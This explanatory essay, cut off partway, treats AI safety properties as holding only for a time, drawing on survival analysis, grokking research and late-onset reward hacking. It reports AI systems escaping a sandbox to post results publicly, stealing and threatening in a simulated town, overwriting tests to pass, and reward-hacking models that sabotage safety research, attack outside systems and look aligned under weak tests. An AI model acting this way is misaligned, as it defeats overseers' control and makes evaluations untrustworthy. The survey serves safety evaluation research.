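# AI safety properties that hold only for a while, and how to estimate how long

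## What it means for a safety property to hold for a limited time

In a 15-day simulation of a small town of AI agents, one agent followed the rules for nine days, then threatened another agent and stole from it twice on the tenth. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports no other violations among the agent's 4,122 actions. A tester who checked the agent on day 3 or day 9 would have accurately given it a perfect score.

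A safety property is a stated behaviour that a system must keep to, such as refusing a class of requests or never deleting a file without approval. Developers usually check it before release with a set of tests, called an evaluation, and report the result as a fact about the system. But an evaluation samples the system at one point, after a certain amount of training, with a certain set of tools, and usually near the start of a run. To study how long a result holds beyond that point, researchers borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a breakdown, and from the physics of systems that stay in one state for a long time before leaving it.

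How often a model breaks a safety rule can depend heavily on when in an interaction it is tested. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents received a task with a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and the user later told them to resume the task without repeating the rule. After a short intervening exchange, GPT-5.5 completed the task in violation of the rule in 1.0% of cases. After a long and entirely friendly exchange, it did so in 12.4% of cases. Restating the rule at the end of the long exchange lowered the rate to 1.0% again.

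OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the problem in a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had instructions to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the software barrier around it) and posted them publicly. Earlier models had given up sooner, and the existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour. There is still little research on the question. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern and finds 105 on behaviour and 14 on validity over time.

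### Clocks

Saying how long a safety property holds requires a unit for counting the system's exposure to risk, called a clock here. While a developer is still adjusting a model's weights, the natural clock is training steps. After release, it may be the number of updates. For a system in use, it may be turns of conversation, hours of running, or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Calendar days are the right choice when the threat comes from outside, such as attackers inventing new techniques. These clocks advance at different rates. For example, if an agent is idle over a weekend, the calendar clock advances two days while the token clock doesn't advance at all.

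How long a safety property holds is most usefully measured in a unit that tracks how risk builds up. Shen and colleagues count safety-critical opportunities, the moments at which the agent could break the rule. Suppose an email agent has a 1% chance of making an unapproved deletion each time a deletion comes up. In an office where deletions come up five times a day, the chance of at least one violation in a week is about 30%. In an office where they come up a hundred times a day, the chance is about 63% after one day. An estimate in calendar days made for the first office would be badly wrong for the second, even though the agent is the same.

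Exposure also adds up across copies. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing each hour, a single copy will very probably get through the next hour, but there is only a 37% chance that a thousand independent copies all will. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to specify whether it covers one run or the whole fleet.

Sometimes the best unit for measuring how long a safety property holds differs between models on the same task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under rules against copying the original or using the internet. In 10 of 12 rule-breaking runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the agent broke the rules before it first replaced its history with a summary, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. For two GPT models, only 1 of 21 rule-breaking runs had a violation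 before the first summary. Summaries can lose rules, so counting summaries is a natural measure to try for the GPT models, but it would be useless for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues do not claim that the lost rules caused the violations.

### Four ways a safe period ends

Slow drift is the easiest case to forecast because behaviour changes a little with each update or each hour, and a few measurements along the way will show the trend. If a model refuses 99% of a class of dangerous requests today and loses 0.2 percentage points with every update, it will reach a 95% floor after twenty updates. This forecast assumes that the rate of decline stays constant. It also requires testers to record the actual refusal rates, because a record of only "pass" or "fail" hides the decline until the first failure.

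A safe period can also end through hidden build-up followed by a quick change. During a long plateau, measured behaviour hardly changes while the underlying system does. A rope whose strands break one by one inside its sheath, for example, holds its full load until it snaps. Extrapolating from the plateau predicts that the property will hold for ever, and more tests of the same kind only increase confidence in that wrong forecast. Measuring the build-up itself helps. In a neural network, this usually means measuring an internal quantity rather than the outputs, and someone has to work out beforehand which quantity matters.

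A safety property can also end by chance, without anything wearing out first. A ball in a shallow dip in a constantly shaken tray rattles about and rolls back many times, until one series of jolts happens to carry it over the rim. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but the system eventually leaves it. The ball looks the same an hour before it escapes as it did in its first hour, so you can't predict when it will escape by watching it, however closely. The average wait over many balls is predictable, and it is longer if the dip is deeper or the shaking gentler. For a language model, the shaking comes from the randomness in choosing each token and from the variety of inputs.

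Behaviour can also change suddenly after a discrete event, such as when a provider swaps the model, an administrator grants a new permission, or a user connects another tool. The length of the steady period before the event doesn't help predict whether behaviour will change. Forecasting therefore depends mostly on knowing which events are coming. A developer who controls the schedule can retest at each change, but a customer who rents a model through the provider's servers may not learn of the change.

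Real failures are harder to classify. The agent in the simulated town broke the rules after a neighbour running on another company's model had burned down the agent's home twice. But the neighbour had been setting fires since day 4, and the agent had a persistent memory, so something like resentful notes may have been building up for days. One run is not enough to tell whether the agent broke the rules because its home was burned down or because of this gradual build-up.

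Rerunning the same scenario with different random seeds can be a better test. If failures happen by chance, some runs should fail early, some late and some never. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. In runs that reached all the required outcomes, the first breach of a permission came at a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of those runs it came in the first third. These timings look scattered, but of 256 pairings of a model with a scenario in which a breach occurred, 68% had a breach under two or more seeds. Much of the risk seems to lie at particular steps of particular scenarios, in which case elapsed time mainly measures how long an agent takes to reach those steps.

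### Survival, hazard, half-life and censoring

Given a definition of failure, the onset is the time of the first failure. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, apply both to conversations in which a user keeps pressing a model to abandon a correct answer. Their clock counts turns, and the event is the first answer that conflicts with the original one. To be clean after three turns, a conversation has to get through each of them in order, so the probabilities multiply:

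S(3) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3))

An agent with a constant hazard of 0.1% an hour has a 97.6% chance (0.999^24) of lasting a day without failure and a 48.7% chance of lasting 30 days. Its half-life, the time by which its survival probability has fallen to one half, is 693 hours, or just under 29 days. A 50% chance of survival is a poor standard for safety. If the requirement is a 99% chance of no failure, this agent meets it for only ten hours.

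*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) explains that under a constant hazard, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour does not depend on how long it has already run without failing. After 29 days without a failure, its half-life from that point is still 693 hours, the same as on the day it started. Doubling the duration squares the survival probability, so 97.6% for one day becomes 95.3% for two.

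Ord found that a constant hazard fits the success rates of AI agents on 170 software and research tasks about as well as the more complicated curve that the evaluation group METR had used. Time here means how long a human would need for the task, and a failure means not finishing the task rather than breaking a safety rule. Ord presents the fit as suggestive and leaves open whether it extends to other tasks. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses the same exponential shape to describe how evidence about AI systems ages, but only as a heuristic. Anyone who quotes a half-life for a safety property is assuming a constant hazard and should have a reason for that assumption.

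The average hazard can fall over time even if no single run becomes safer. Suppose half of all runs have a hazard of 0.19% an hour and the other half 0.01%, and nobody can tell them apart. The average at the start is 0.1%. After 30 days most of the risky runs have failed, and the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.05%, so the agents appear to have become twice as safe with age. Statisticians call these hidden differences between runs frailty. Ord raises the same possibility for success rates, where a mixture of people of different ability, or of easier and harder tasks given to an AI agent, would produce a hazard that seems to fall.

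A system may never fail even if its hazard never reaches zero. Shen and colleagues prove, without assuming that opportunities are independent, that failure is eventually certain if the hazard at each opportunity stays above a series of lower bounds whose sum grows without limit. In the simplest case, the hazard never falls below a constant ε, so the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. But if the hazard falls fast enough, some runs never fail. With a hazard of 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, exactly half of all runs never fail, whereas with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every run eventually fails. A tester who sees the hazard falling therefore still needs to know how quickly it falls, which is hard to learn from a short test.

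Most tests stop before every run has failed. A run is censored if it ends, or somebody stops it, before any failure, so that only a lower limit on its failure time is known. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The event was the first claim of the small reward. About one episode in six ended that way, and the rest were censored at step 20. Recording the step of each claim let them separate early risk from late risk, which a final success rate combines.

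Censored runs are easy to mishandle. With the earlier hazard of 0.1% an hour, the average time to failure is 1,000 hours. Suppose a laboratory watches many such agents for 30 days each. If it discards the agents that did not fail, the average time to failure among the rest is about 318 hours. If it treats the survivors as having failed at the end of the 30 days, the average is about 513 hours. Dividing the number of failures by the total hours that all the agents ran, including the survivors, gives the correct hazard of 0.1% an hour. This works because the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes over time, fitting a curve to the observed runs takes more care.

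### The form of a time-limited claim

With these quantities in hand, a safety claim with a time limit can take this form:

> For this configuration, under this use, the probability of event E before time t is at most δ, with stated confidence.

For the agent above, if E is an unapproved deletion and δ is 1%, t would be ten hours. The bound δ describes the system's behavior, while the confidence level measures how strong the evidence for that bound is. At 95% confidence, if a system exceeds the bound, the testing method would wrongly approve it at most one time in twenty. A small δ with low confidence is a strong claim based on weak evidence, which readers can't see if only one of the two numbers is quoted.

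The time t sets the validity period, which is how long the claim holds. *Position* (2026) argues that evaluation scores lose validity over time and should come with a validity period. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain this period and the justification for it.

"Under this use" covers the workload, the users and the length of the runs. Li and colleagues measured hazards in conversations with up to eight hostile follow-ups, so we can't assume the same hazards apply when a customer asks about a parcel.

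"This configuration" is harder to specify, because an agent includes more than its model. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, records the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, controls and monitoring behind each piece of evidence. For a model on a provider's servers, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds the date of access, an identifier for the exact version, and whether anyone reproduced the result after an update. A claim that holds more components fixed is easier to support, but routine changes make it stop applying sooner.

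The other agents in the environment may also belong on the list. The agent that turned to theft in the simulated town had a counterpart with the same model and role in a town where every agent ran on Claude, and the counterpart committed no violations in 1,826 actions. This difference alone is weak evidence, because the first agent committed only three violations in 4,122 actions, and at that rate an agent would have about a one in four chance of committing none in 1,826. The evidence is stronger because no agent in the all-Claude town ever committed assault, theft or arson.

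The choice of event depends partly on whether a failure can be undone. Shen and colleagues contrast a botched task, which the agent can usually retry, with a breach that nobody can reverse, such as a deletion. The time to the first failure is the relevant measure for irreversible failures, but for recoverable ones, how often they happen and how long they last may be more useful to a user. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests models that control robots, contains both kinds, and counting each failure as one violation would treat them as equal. When a robot pressed too hard, the excess force typically lasted one to four control steps, at most a fifth of a second. When it displaced a bystander object, the object typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps.

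Even with everything else settled, the definition of failure can change how long a safety property counts as holding by a factor of three or more. Suppose an agent produces one output per step, and the chance of a bad output doubles every 20 steps, reaching one half at step 140, but the first bad output happens to come at step 40.

| Event that ends the safe period | Step | Average number of bad outputs by that step, over many reruns |
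|---|---|---|
| First bad output | 40 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a bad output reaches 5% | 74 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a bad output reaches 10% | 94 | 2.9 |
| Half of all outputs are bad | 140 | 14.6 |

So 40 steps and 140 steps are both correct answers to how long the property held in this run. The first failure is the stricter criterion, but it is also noisier. If the run were repeated many times, about one rerun in nine would have failed by step 20, and about one in six would still have no failures at step 80. The thresholds are the same in every rerun, but they can't be determined from a single run because each step yields only one good or bad output. They also allow failures before they are reached, nearly fifteen for the 50% threshold, which may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy wording but hardly if they are deleted files.

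The all-Claude town shows the same effect in real data. If failure means assault, theft or arson, the town had no failures to the end, so its failure time is censored. The safe period ended on 7 April, after nine dates without a flag, if failure instead means deception flagged by an automated classifier. The classifier raised 29 flags in all, 11 of them for experiments that the agents had openly declared, in which they spread a false claim to see how others would respond. Akkil and colleagues leave open, as a matter of definition, whether those 11 count.

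## Long plateaus in training: grokking and the collapse that can follow it

The best-studied case of hidden build-up followed by a quick change comes from small neural networks that learn arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. With 97 numbers instead of 12, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. A researcher trains the network on half of them and keeps the other half as a test. Each training step slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the training sums. Soon the network has memorised the training sums and answers them all correctly, but on the test sums it does little better than guessing, which would be right about once in 97 tries. Further training seems to change nothing for a long time, and then test accuracy rises abruptly to nearly 100%.

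*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named this delayed generalisation, meaning delayed success on unseen examples. In the paper's most extreme run, on division instead of addition, the network mastered the training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps. It needed close to a million to do as well on the test examples, and it made very little progress on them before step 100,000. Tests at steps 2,000, 20,000 and 90,000 would have given nearly the same result, so a tester could easily have taken it as final. The wait also grew sharply with less data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25–30% of all examples, a 1% cut in the training data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%.

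The sudden change in grokking is an improvement, but grokking matters for safety because a similar plateau can also end in a decline, as a 2023 account of how grokking works implied.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes answers by a general rule. The memorising circuit forms quickly, while the generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Efficiency matters because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once both circuits fit the training data, further training strengthens the more efficient one while the other shrinks, so test accuracy rises. They tested this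 explanation in a toy model with two ready-made circuits. Test performance never improved when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it improved without a delay when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

A network needs larger weights to memorise a larger dataset, but the weights it needs for a general rule stay the same size. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. If a developer keeps training a grokked network on a dataset well below that size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they call ungrokking, and then observed it in experiments. By their account, removing examples is enough to cause it. Ungrokking takes further training to appear, so a developer who retested the network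 straight after reducing the dataset would probably still find excellent accuracy.

### What sets the length of the plateau

An early explanation for the delay in grokking was the size of the network's weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, have since proved bounds on the delay for ridge regression, which fits a linear formula to data while penalizing large coefficients.

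Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the formula has 1,000 coefficients and there are 100 training examples. The examples pin down the coefficients in only 100 directions, and training quickly gets those right. In the other 900 directions, changing the coefficients makes no difference to the training error, so they keep their random starting values and spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay wears them away. If λ is the strength of weight decay and η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), the leftover part shrinks by a fraction ηλ per step. To shrink from size a to size b, it needs about

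t = (1/ηλ) · log(a/b)

steps, where log is the natural logarithm. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

With the default settings in Xu and colleagues' experiments (η = 1 and λ = 0.0001), the bounds imply that training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while test error stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000. With a tenth of the weight decay, the bound for test error rises to about 120,000 steps and the bound for training error barely changes. The delays they measured followed the same pattern, and delays in a two-layer neural network, which the proof does not cover, roughly followed it too. The proof assumes noise-free data and a target that the model can represent exactly.

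In this setting, only the test results stay flat during the plateau. The leftover coefficients shrink steadily throughout, so anyone who measured them could forecast when the plateau would end.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, apply similar reasoning to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They track V, the squared weight norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights. V_mem is its value when the network has memorised the training data, and V_post is its value after grokking. If V shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, then V_post = V_mem × (1 − γ)^t, and for small γ this gives

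delay ≈ (1/γ) · log(V_mem / V_post)

For modular addition at their standard settings, γ was 0.00141. The ratio of the two norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5, depending on how many numbers the clock had, so the formula gives delays of about 1,430 to 2,380 steps. The table compares the formula's predictions with some of the average delays they measured, using the slightly higher rates they found for multiplication where applicable.

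| Task | V_mem / V_post | Delay from the formula (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 53 numbers | 28.5 | 2,380 | 2,086 |
| Addition, 97 numbers | 14.0 | 1,870 | 950 |
| Addition, 127 numbers | 7.5 | 1,430 | 585 |
| Multiplication, 53 numbers | 40.6 | 2,060 | 4,280 |
| Multiplication, 97 numbers | 24.4 | 2,050 | 3,320 |

Among the addition runs, the formula ranks the delays correctly but overestimates them, in one case by a factor of more than two. (The predictions that Truong and colleagues report for these runs are lower, at 1,004 to 1,679 steps, and correspond to a γ of about 0.002.) For multiplication, the formula underestimates the delays. With 97 numbers, multiplication took about three and a half times as long as addition, and the difference in norm ratios accounts for only a small part of that.

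The full set of 293 runs supports the broader picture better than the exact formula. Every network with weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0 grokked, and the average grokking step fell from 12,700 to 2,100 as weight decay rose. At 0.01 or below, none grokked within 15,000 steps. At 5.0, none grokked because weight decay that strong stops the network from memorising. On a third task, V was higher at the end of training than at memorisation. Under the theory, no delay can occur in that case, and none of the 15 runs had one.

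Truong and colleagues also tested whether the formula can forecast a delay in advance, using only the first 100 or so steps after memorisation. The mean error was 34.6% over 60 runs, all at one setting. The delay at that setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 19%, so using the average of earlier runs as the forecast would have given a mean error of only about 15%. The formula is useful for settings that nobody has tried, but the multiplication results suggest that its accuracy is less certain there. The forecast was too long in 57 of the 60 runs. This wastes some computing time if a researcher is waiting for a network to improve, but if someone is relying on a safe plateau, it would mean that the property failed earlier than predicted.

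### Holding the weights at a fixed size

In all these runs the norm falls before the network groks, but that doesn't show that the fall causes grokking. An overlapping team tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a small network on addition with 59 numbers and recorded its weight norm when it grokked. They then trained it again and, from a point after memorisation, rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They repeated each setting with 16 random seeds.

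| Held norm, as a multiple of the norm at which the free network grokked | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network could grok at every one of these norms, so it doesn't have to reach a particular norm first. But the wait before grokking grew exponentially with the held norm up to a multiple of about 1.25, slightly more than doubling for each extra 10%, and grew more slowly beyond that.

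No run at 1.30 had grokked by step 20,000. The team had stopped their earlier runs at that step and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking altogether. When they extended the limit to 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 runs at each learning rate grokked. The earlier runs were censored, meaning they ended before grokking could be observed, and the team had mistaken a long delay for a permanent failure to grok.

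The delay is logarithmic in one experiment and exponential in the other because the network leaves the plateau in different ways. In free training, weight decay keeps shrinking the norm, and the delay is the time this shrinking takes. Starting with a norm 30% higher adds about 370 steps at the rate of 0.00141. Under the clamp the norm can't shrink, so the network has to form the general solution at the imposed norm, and a norm 30% higher added almost 24,000 steps. Exponential waiting times also occur when a system leaves a state by chance, although the clamping experiment does not establish that this is the reason here. Anyone who applies a delay formula from one training set-up to another therefore needs to check that the network can leave the plateau in the same way.

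Several researchers deny that the norm is the cause, and Truong and colleagues summarise their evidence. Golechha observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. Notsawo and colleagues produced it by pushing weights towards other kinds of simplicity, such as having many zeros, and the norm often grew. Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse network generalised sooner than a dense one with the same norm. Lyle and colleagues argue that the important quantity is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. The million-step run by Power and colleagues also used no weight decay, so weight decay can't have ended that plateau.

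The clamping experiment is evidence against part of this argument. Changing the learning rate, and so the size of the updates, by a factor of eight changed the wait by a factor of about two in the slowest runs, whereas varying the norm across the range in the table changed it by a factor of 19. But the norm's effect largely disappeared in a network with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers so that the overall size of most weights hardly affects the output. The norm seems to control the timing in networks where it also sets the scale of the output. In other networks, a plateau can end for other reasons, and the norm law does not predict when.

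### Anti-grokking: losing the ability again

Most grokking experiments stop soon after test accuracy peaks. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued training for ten million steps. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 1,000 MNIST images and no weight decay. Training accuracy levelled off at close to 100% between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy began to climb after step 100,000 and peaked at around step one million. By step ten million it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

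Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. The network stayed above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits, so it kept part of its ability, although they describe the fall as a return to chance. A small transformer trained on modular addition also fell, from 97% to 68% accuracy on average. Earlier researchers trained similar digit networks without weight decay and reported no collapse, but they stopped training much sooner.

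When Prakash and Martin repeated the digit experiment with a small amount of weight decay (0.01), test accuracy slipped slightly from its peak and then stayed close to it for a long plateau instead of collapsing. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) had earlier reported the same contrast for the digit network. The likely reason is that without weight decay, nothing keeps individual weights small. By the end of the collapsed run, one weight in the first layer had reached about −14.8, far outside the range at peak accuracy. Some patterns in that layer had come to resemble particular digits, which suggests that the network had gone back to memorising its training images.

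In ungrokking, weight decay causes the loss of generalisation, because on a small dataset it favours memorising. But in the digit network, which kept its original dataset, weight decay prevented most of the loss. So a developer can't assume that more weight decay always makes generalisation last longer. The evidence for anti-grokking is still limited. It comes from one pair of researchers and two small tasks, and the digit network started with weights eight times their usual size.

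### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, can also disappear during training. In-weights learning instead relies on associations that the model stored during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where either method led to correct predictions. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to in-weights learning, across a range of model sizes and datasets.

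The training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was the main measure of progress here, and it kept falling while the ability faded. A developer who watched only the loss would have had no reason to stop. In the digit network, by contrast, training accuracy was already perfect and did not change during the collapse.

Researchers are still working on why in-context learning fades. A later paper cited in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes both the appearance and the fading to "strategy coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition between strategies. If that is right, the process resembles the competition between circuits in grokking, except that the more flexible method loses.

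### From small tasks to safety behaviour in large models

Forecasting the end of a plateau with the norm law requires V_post, the network's norm after the change. Researchers can get this value from earlier runs for modular addition, but nobody knows which internal quantity, if any, is moving towards a change in a large model that currently refuses dangerous requests, or how far that quantity has to go. The total weight norm is a poor candidate because large language models generally contain normalisation layers, and a layer of this kind weakened the effect in the clamping experiment.

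The law has failed on a problem somewhat closer to safety, in which a network can exploit a misleading cue. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to small photographs so that the colour usually gave away the correct label. They then tested the network on photographs without borders to see whether it had learned to recognise the objects. The law predicts a strong positive correlation between the delay and the inverse of weight decay, but the measured correlation was −0.43. Accuracy on borderless photographs was highest under weak weight decay, at 58–69%, compared with 55–58% under intermediate weight decay, even though the theory implies that a network with weak weight decay should keep relying on the border.

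Training conditions also differ. Ten million steps on 1,000 images of digits, in batches of 200, amount to two million passes over the same data. Developers usually train a large language model on most of its text only a few times. Fine-tuning on a small set of safety examples repeats the data more, but still far fewer than two million times. Xu and colleagues cite several reports of grokking in language models, but also an argument by Jeffares and van der Schaar that grokking may appear only in very specific situations.

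None of these experiments measured refusal, honesty or obedience to a rule, but a similar shift in those behaviours is plausible. A model could pass its refusal tests because it has learned a general rule, or because it has memorised the kinds of request that appeared in training, and further training might move it from one to the other. This remains a hypothesis, and the delay formulas cannot predict when such a shift would happen.

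For large models, the conditions under which a property lasted are a better guide than the step counts. The digit network kept most of its accuracy when weight decay was on. According to Varma and colleagues, a network that has grokked keeps generalising as long as its dataset stays large enough. In-context learning faded where another method served the training objective just as well. A developer who continues to train a model can therefore ask whether the training loss would rise if the safety behaviour disappeared. If it would not, for instance because the new data contain no dangerous requests, a steady record of refusals is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing over the next 10,000 steps. A safety claim should also specify the dataset and weight decay setting it covers, because changing either could end the property well after a retest had shown no problem.

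## Reward hacking that appears late in reinforcement learning

The best evidence of safety failures that follow a long plateau in training comes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Graders often have loopholes. For example, a model learning to code may get full marks by replacing the tests that check its program. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

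A training run can show no reward hacking for hundreds of steps even though the loophole was there from the start. An update can only reinforce something the model has done, so hacking isn't reinforced until the model uses the loophole by chance. After that, each rewarded hack makes the next one a little more likely.

### How a rare hack takes over

Suppose a model hacks in 0.1% of its attempts at first, and each training step multiplies the odds of hacking by e^0.05, or about 1.05. The odds are the chance of hacking divided by the chance of not hacking. If p is the hacking rate after t steps and p₀ is the starting rate, then

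log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + 0.05t

| Step | Hacking rate | Hacks among 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 46 | 1% | 3 |
| 94 | 10% | 25 |
| 138 | 50% | 128 |

The odds of hacking grow by the same factor at every step, but a chart of the hacking rate looks flat for the first 50 steps and then appears to rise suddenly. A chart of the log-odds would be a straight line, which a developer could extend to forecast later rates. However, the low early rates are hard to measure. A tester who reads 100 attempts at step 20 has a 76% chance of finding no hacks.

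In this model, the wait depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting rate. Making the hack ten times rarer at the start adds only 46 steps to the wait, while halving the growth rate doubles it from 138 steps to 276.

How fast a hack spreads during training depends on how well the model's other attempts at the same problem score. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update depends on how many standard deviations each attempt's reward lies from the average for that problem. Suppose one of 16 attempts is a hack that gets full marks. If the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the others are correct solutions that also get full marks, it is only 0.9 above. GRPO therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve without hacking.

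Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a direct test of how the starting rate affects the wait. A small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus whenever one contained a particular word. The last column below shows the growth model's wait if the odds grow by a factor of e^0.23 per step, a value chosen to fit the two most common words.

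| Word | Stories containing it before training | Steps to 50% | Steps in the growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 |

The rarer words took much longer than they would have with steady growth. Prime Intellect attributes this to an early search phase. Each step used 128 stories, so at a starting rate of 0.16%, about four in five batches would contain no "Tuesday" for the update to reinforce. The lowest starting rates are also imprecise. All published rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in the baseline sample.

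A hack can be rare enough that a training run will probably end before it appears. A run of 100 steps with 128 attempts per step makes 12,800 attempts, so a one-in-a-million hack would have only about a 1.3% chance of appearing. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no hack is rare enough to be safe therefore goes beyond the evidence, although such a hack is more likely to appear in a longer run or across many runs.

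Reinforcement learning may also teach the model a capability relevant to reward hacking before any hack is visible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes one such capability, which includes judging whether an answer is correct and predicting whether the grader will accept it.

### From inflated scores to wider misbehaviour

Researchers first measured this kind of failure as over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a proxy reward model that imitates a better source of ratings. The proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the better source peaked and then fell. They tracked training by the distance between the trained model and the original, rather than by the number of steps. The testbed *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows a similar pattern,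 with cheating beginning as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

Reward hacking in training is more harmful if it also changes how a model behaves outside the tasks it hacked. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models which learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

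Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave more often in scenarios unrelated to code, for example by framing a colleague for breaking trading rules. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of hacking, but it learned to hack sooner, and its misalignment scores afterwards ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models trained without the documents. A prompt during training that described hacking as acceptable did prevent the spread of misalignment.

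Reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour less reliably in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Hacking appeared consistently across models and settings, but wider misbehaviour was high on some tests and nearly absent on others. In one run, the model learned to hack and later stopped, so hacking isn't always permanent once it starts.

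In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale, training a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, whereas the starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, so a developer who ran only such tests would have concluded that it was still safe. Anthropic has reported that audits of its released models similarly failed, before release, to reveal the severity of the misalignment behind later cybersecurity incidents.

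### Forecasting the onset before training starts

If the growth of hacking follows a regular pattern, a developer might be able to forecast it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) aims to do this before the run begins. It defines the onset, t₅₀, as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. This is a late criterion, because under the growth model above, with 256 attempts per step, the model would already have produced about 3,500 hacks by then.

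The data come from 325 training runs of Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 of the runs, the prompt included a note that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. The model could write its own version of that function, and the grader would run that version. In the other 20, the prompt included example tests, and the model could hard-code their answers. A hack earned the same reward as a correct program. A detector labelled every attempt as correct, hacking or other.

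The runs followed 33 recipes, which differed in features such as the model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate.

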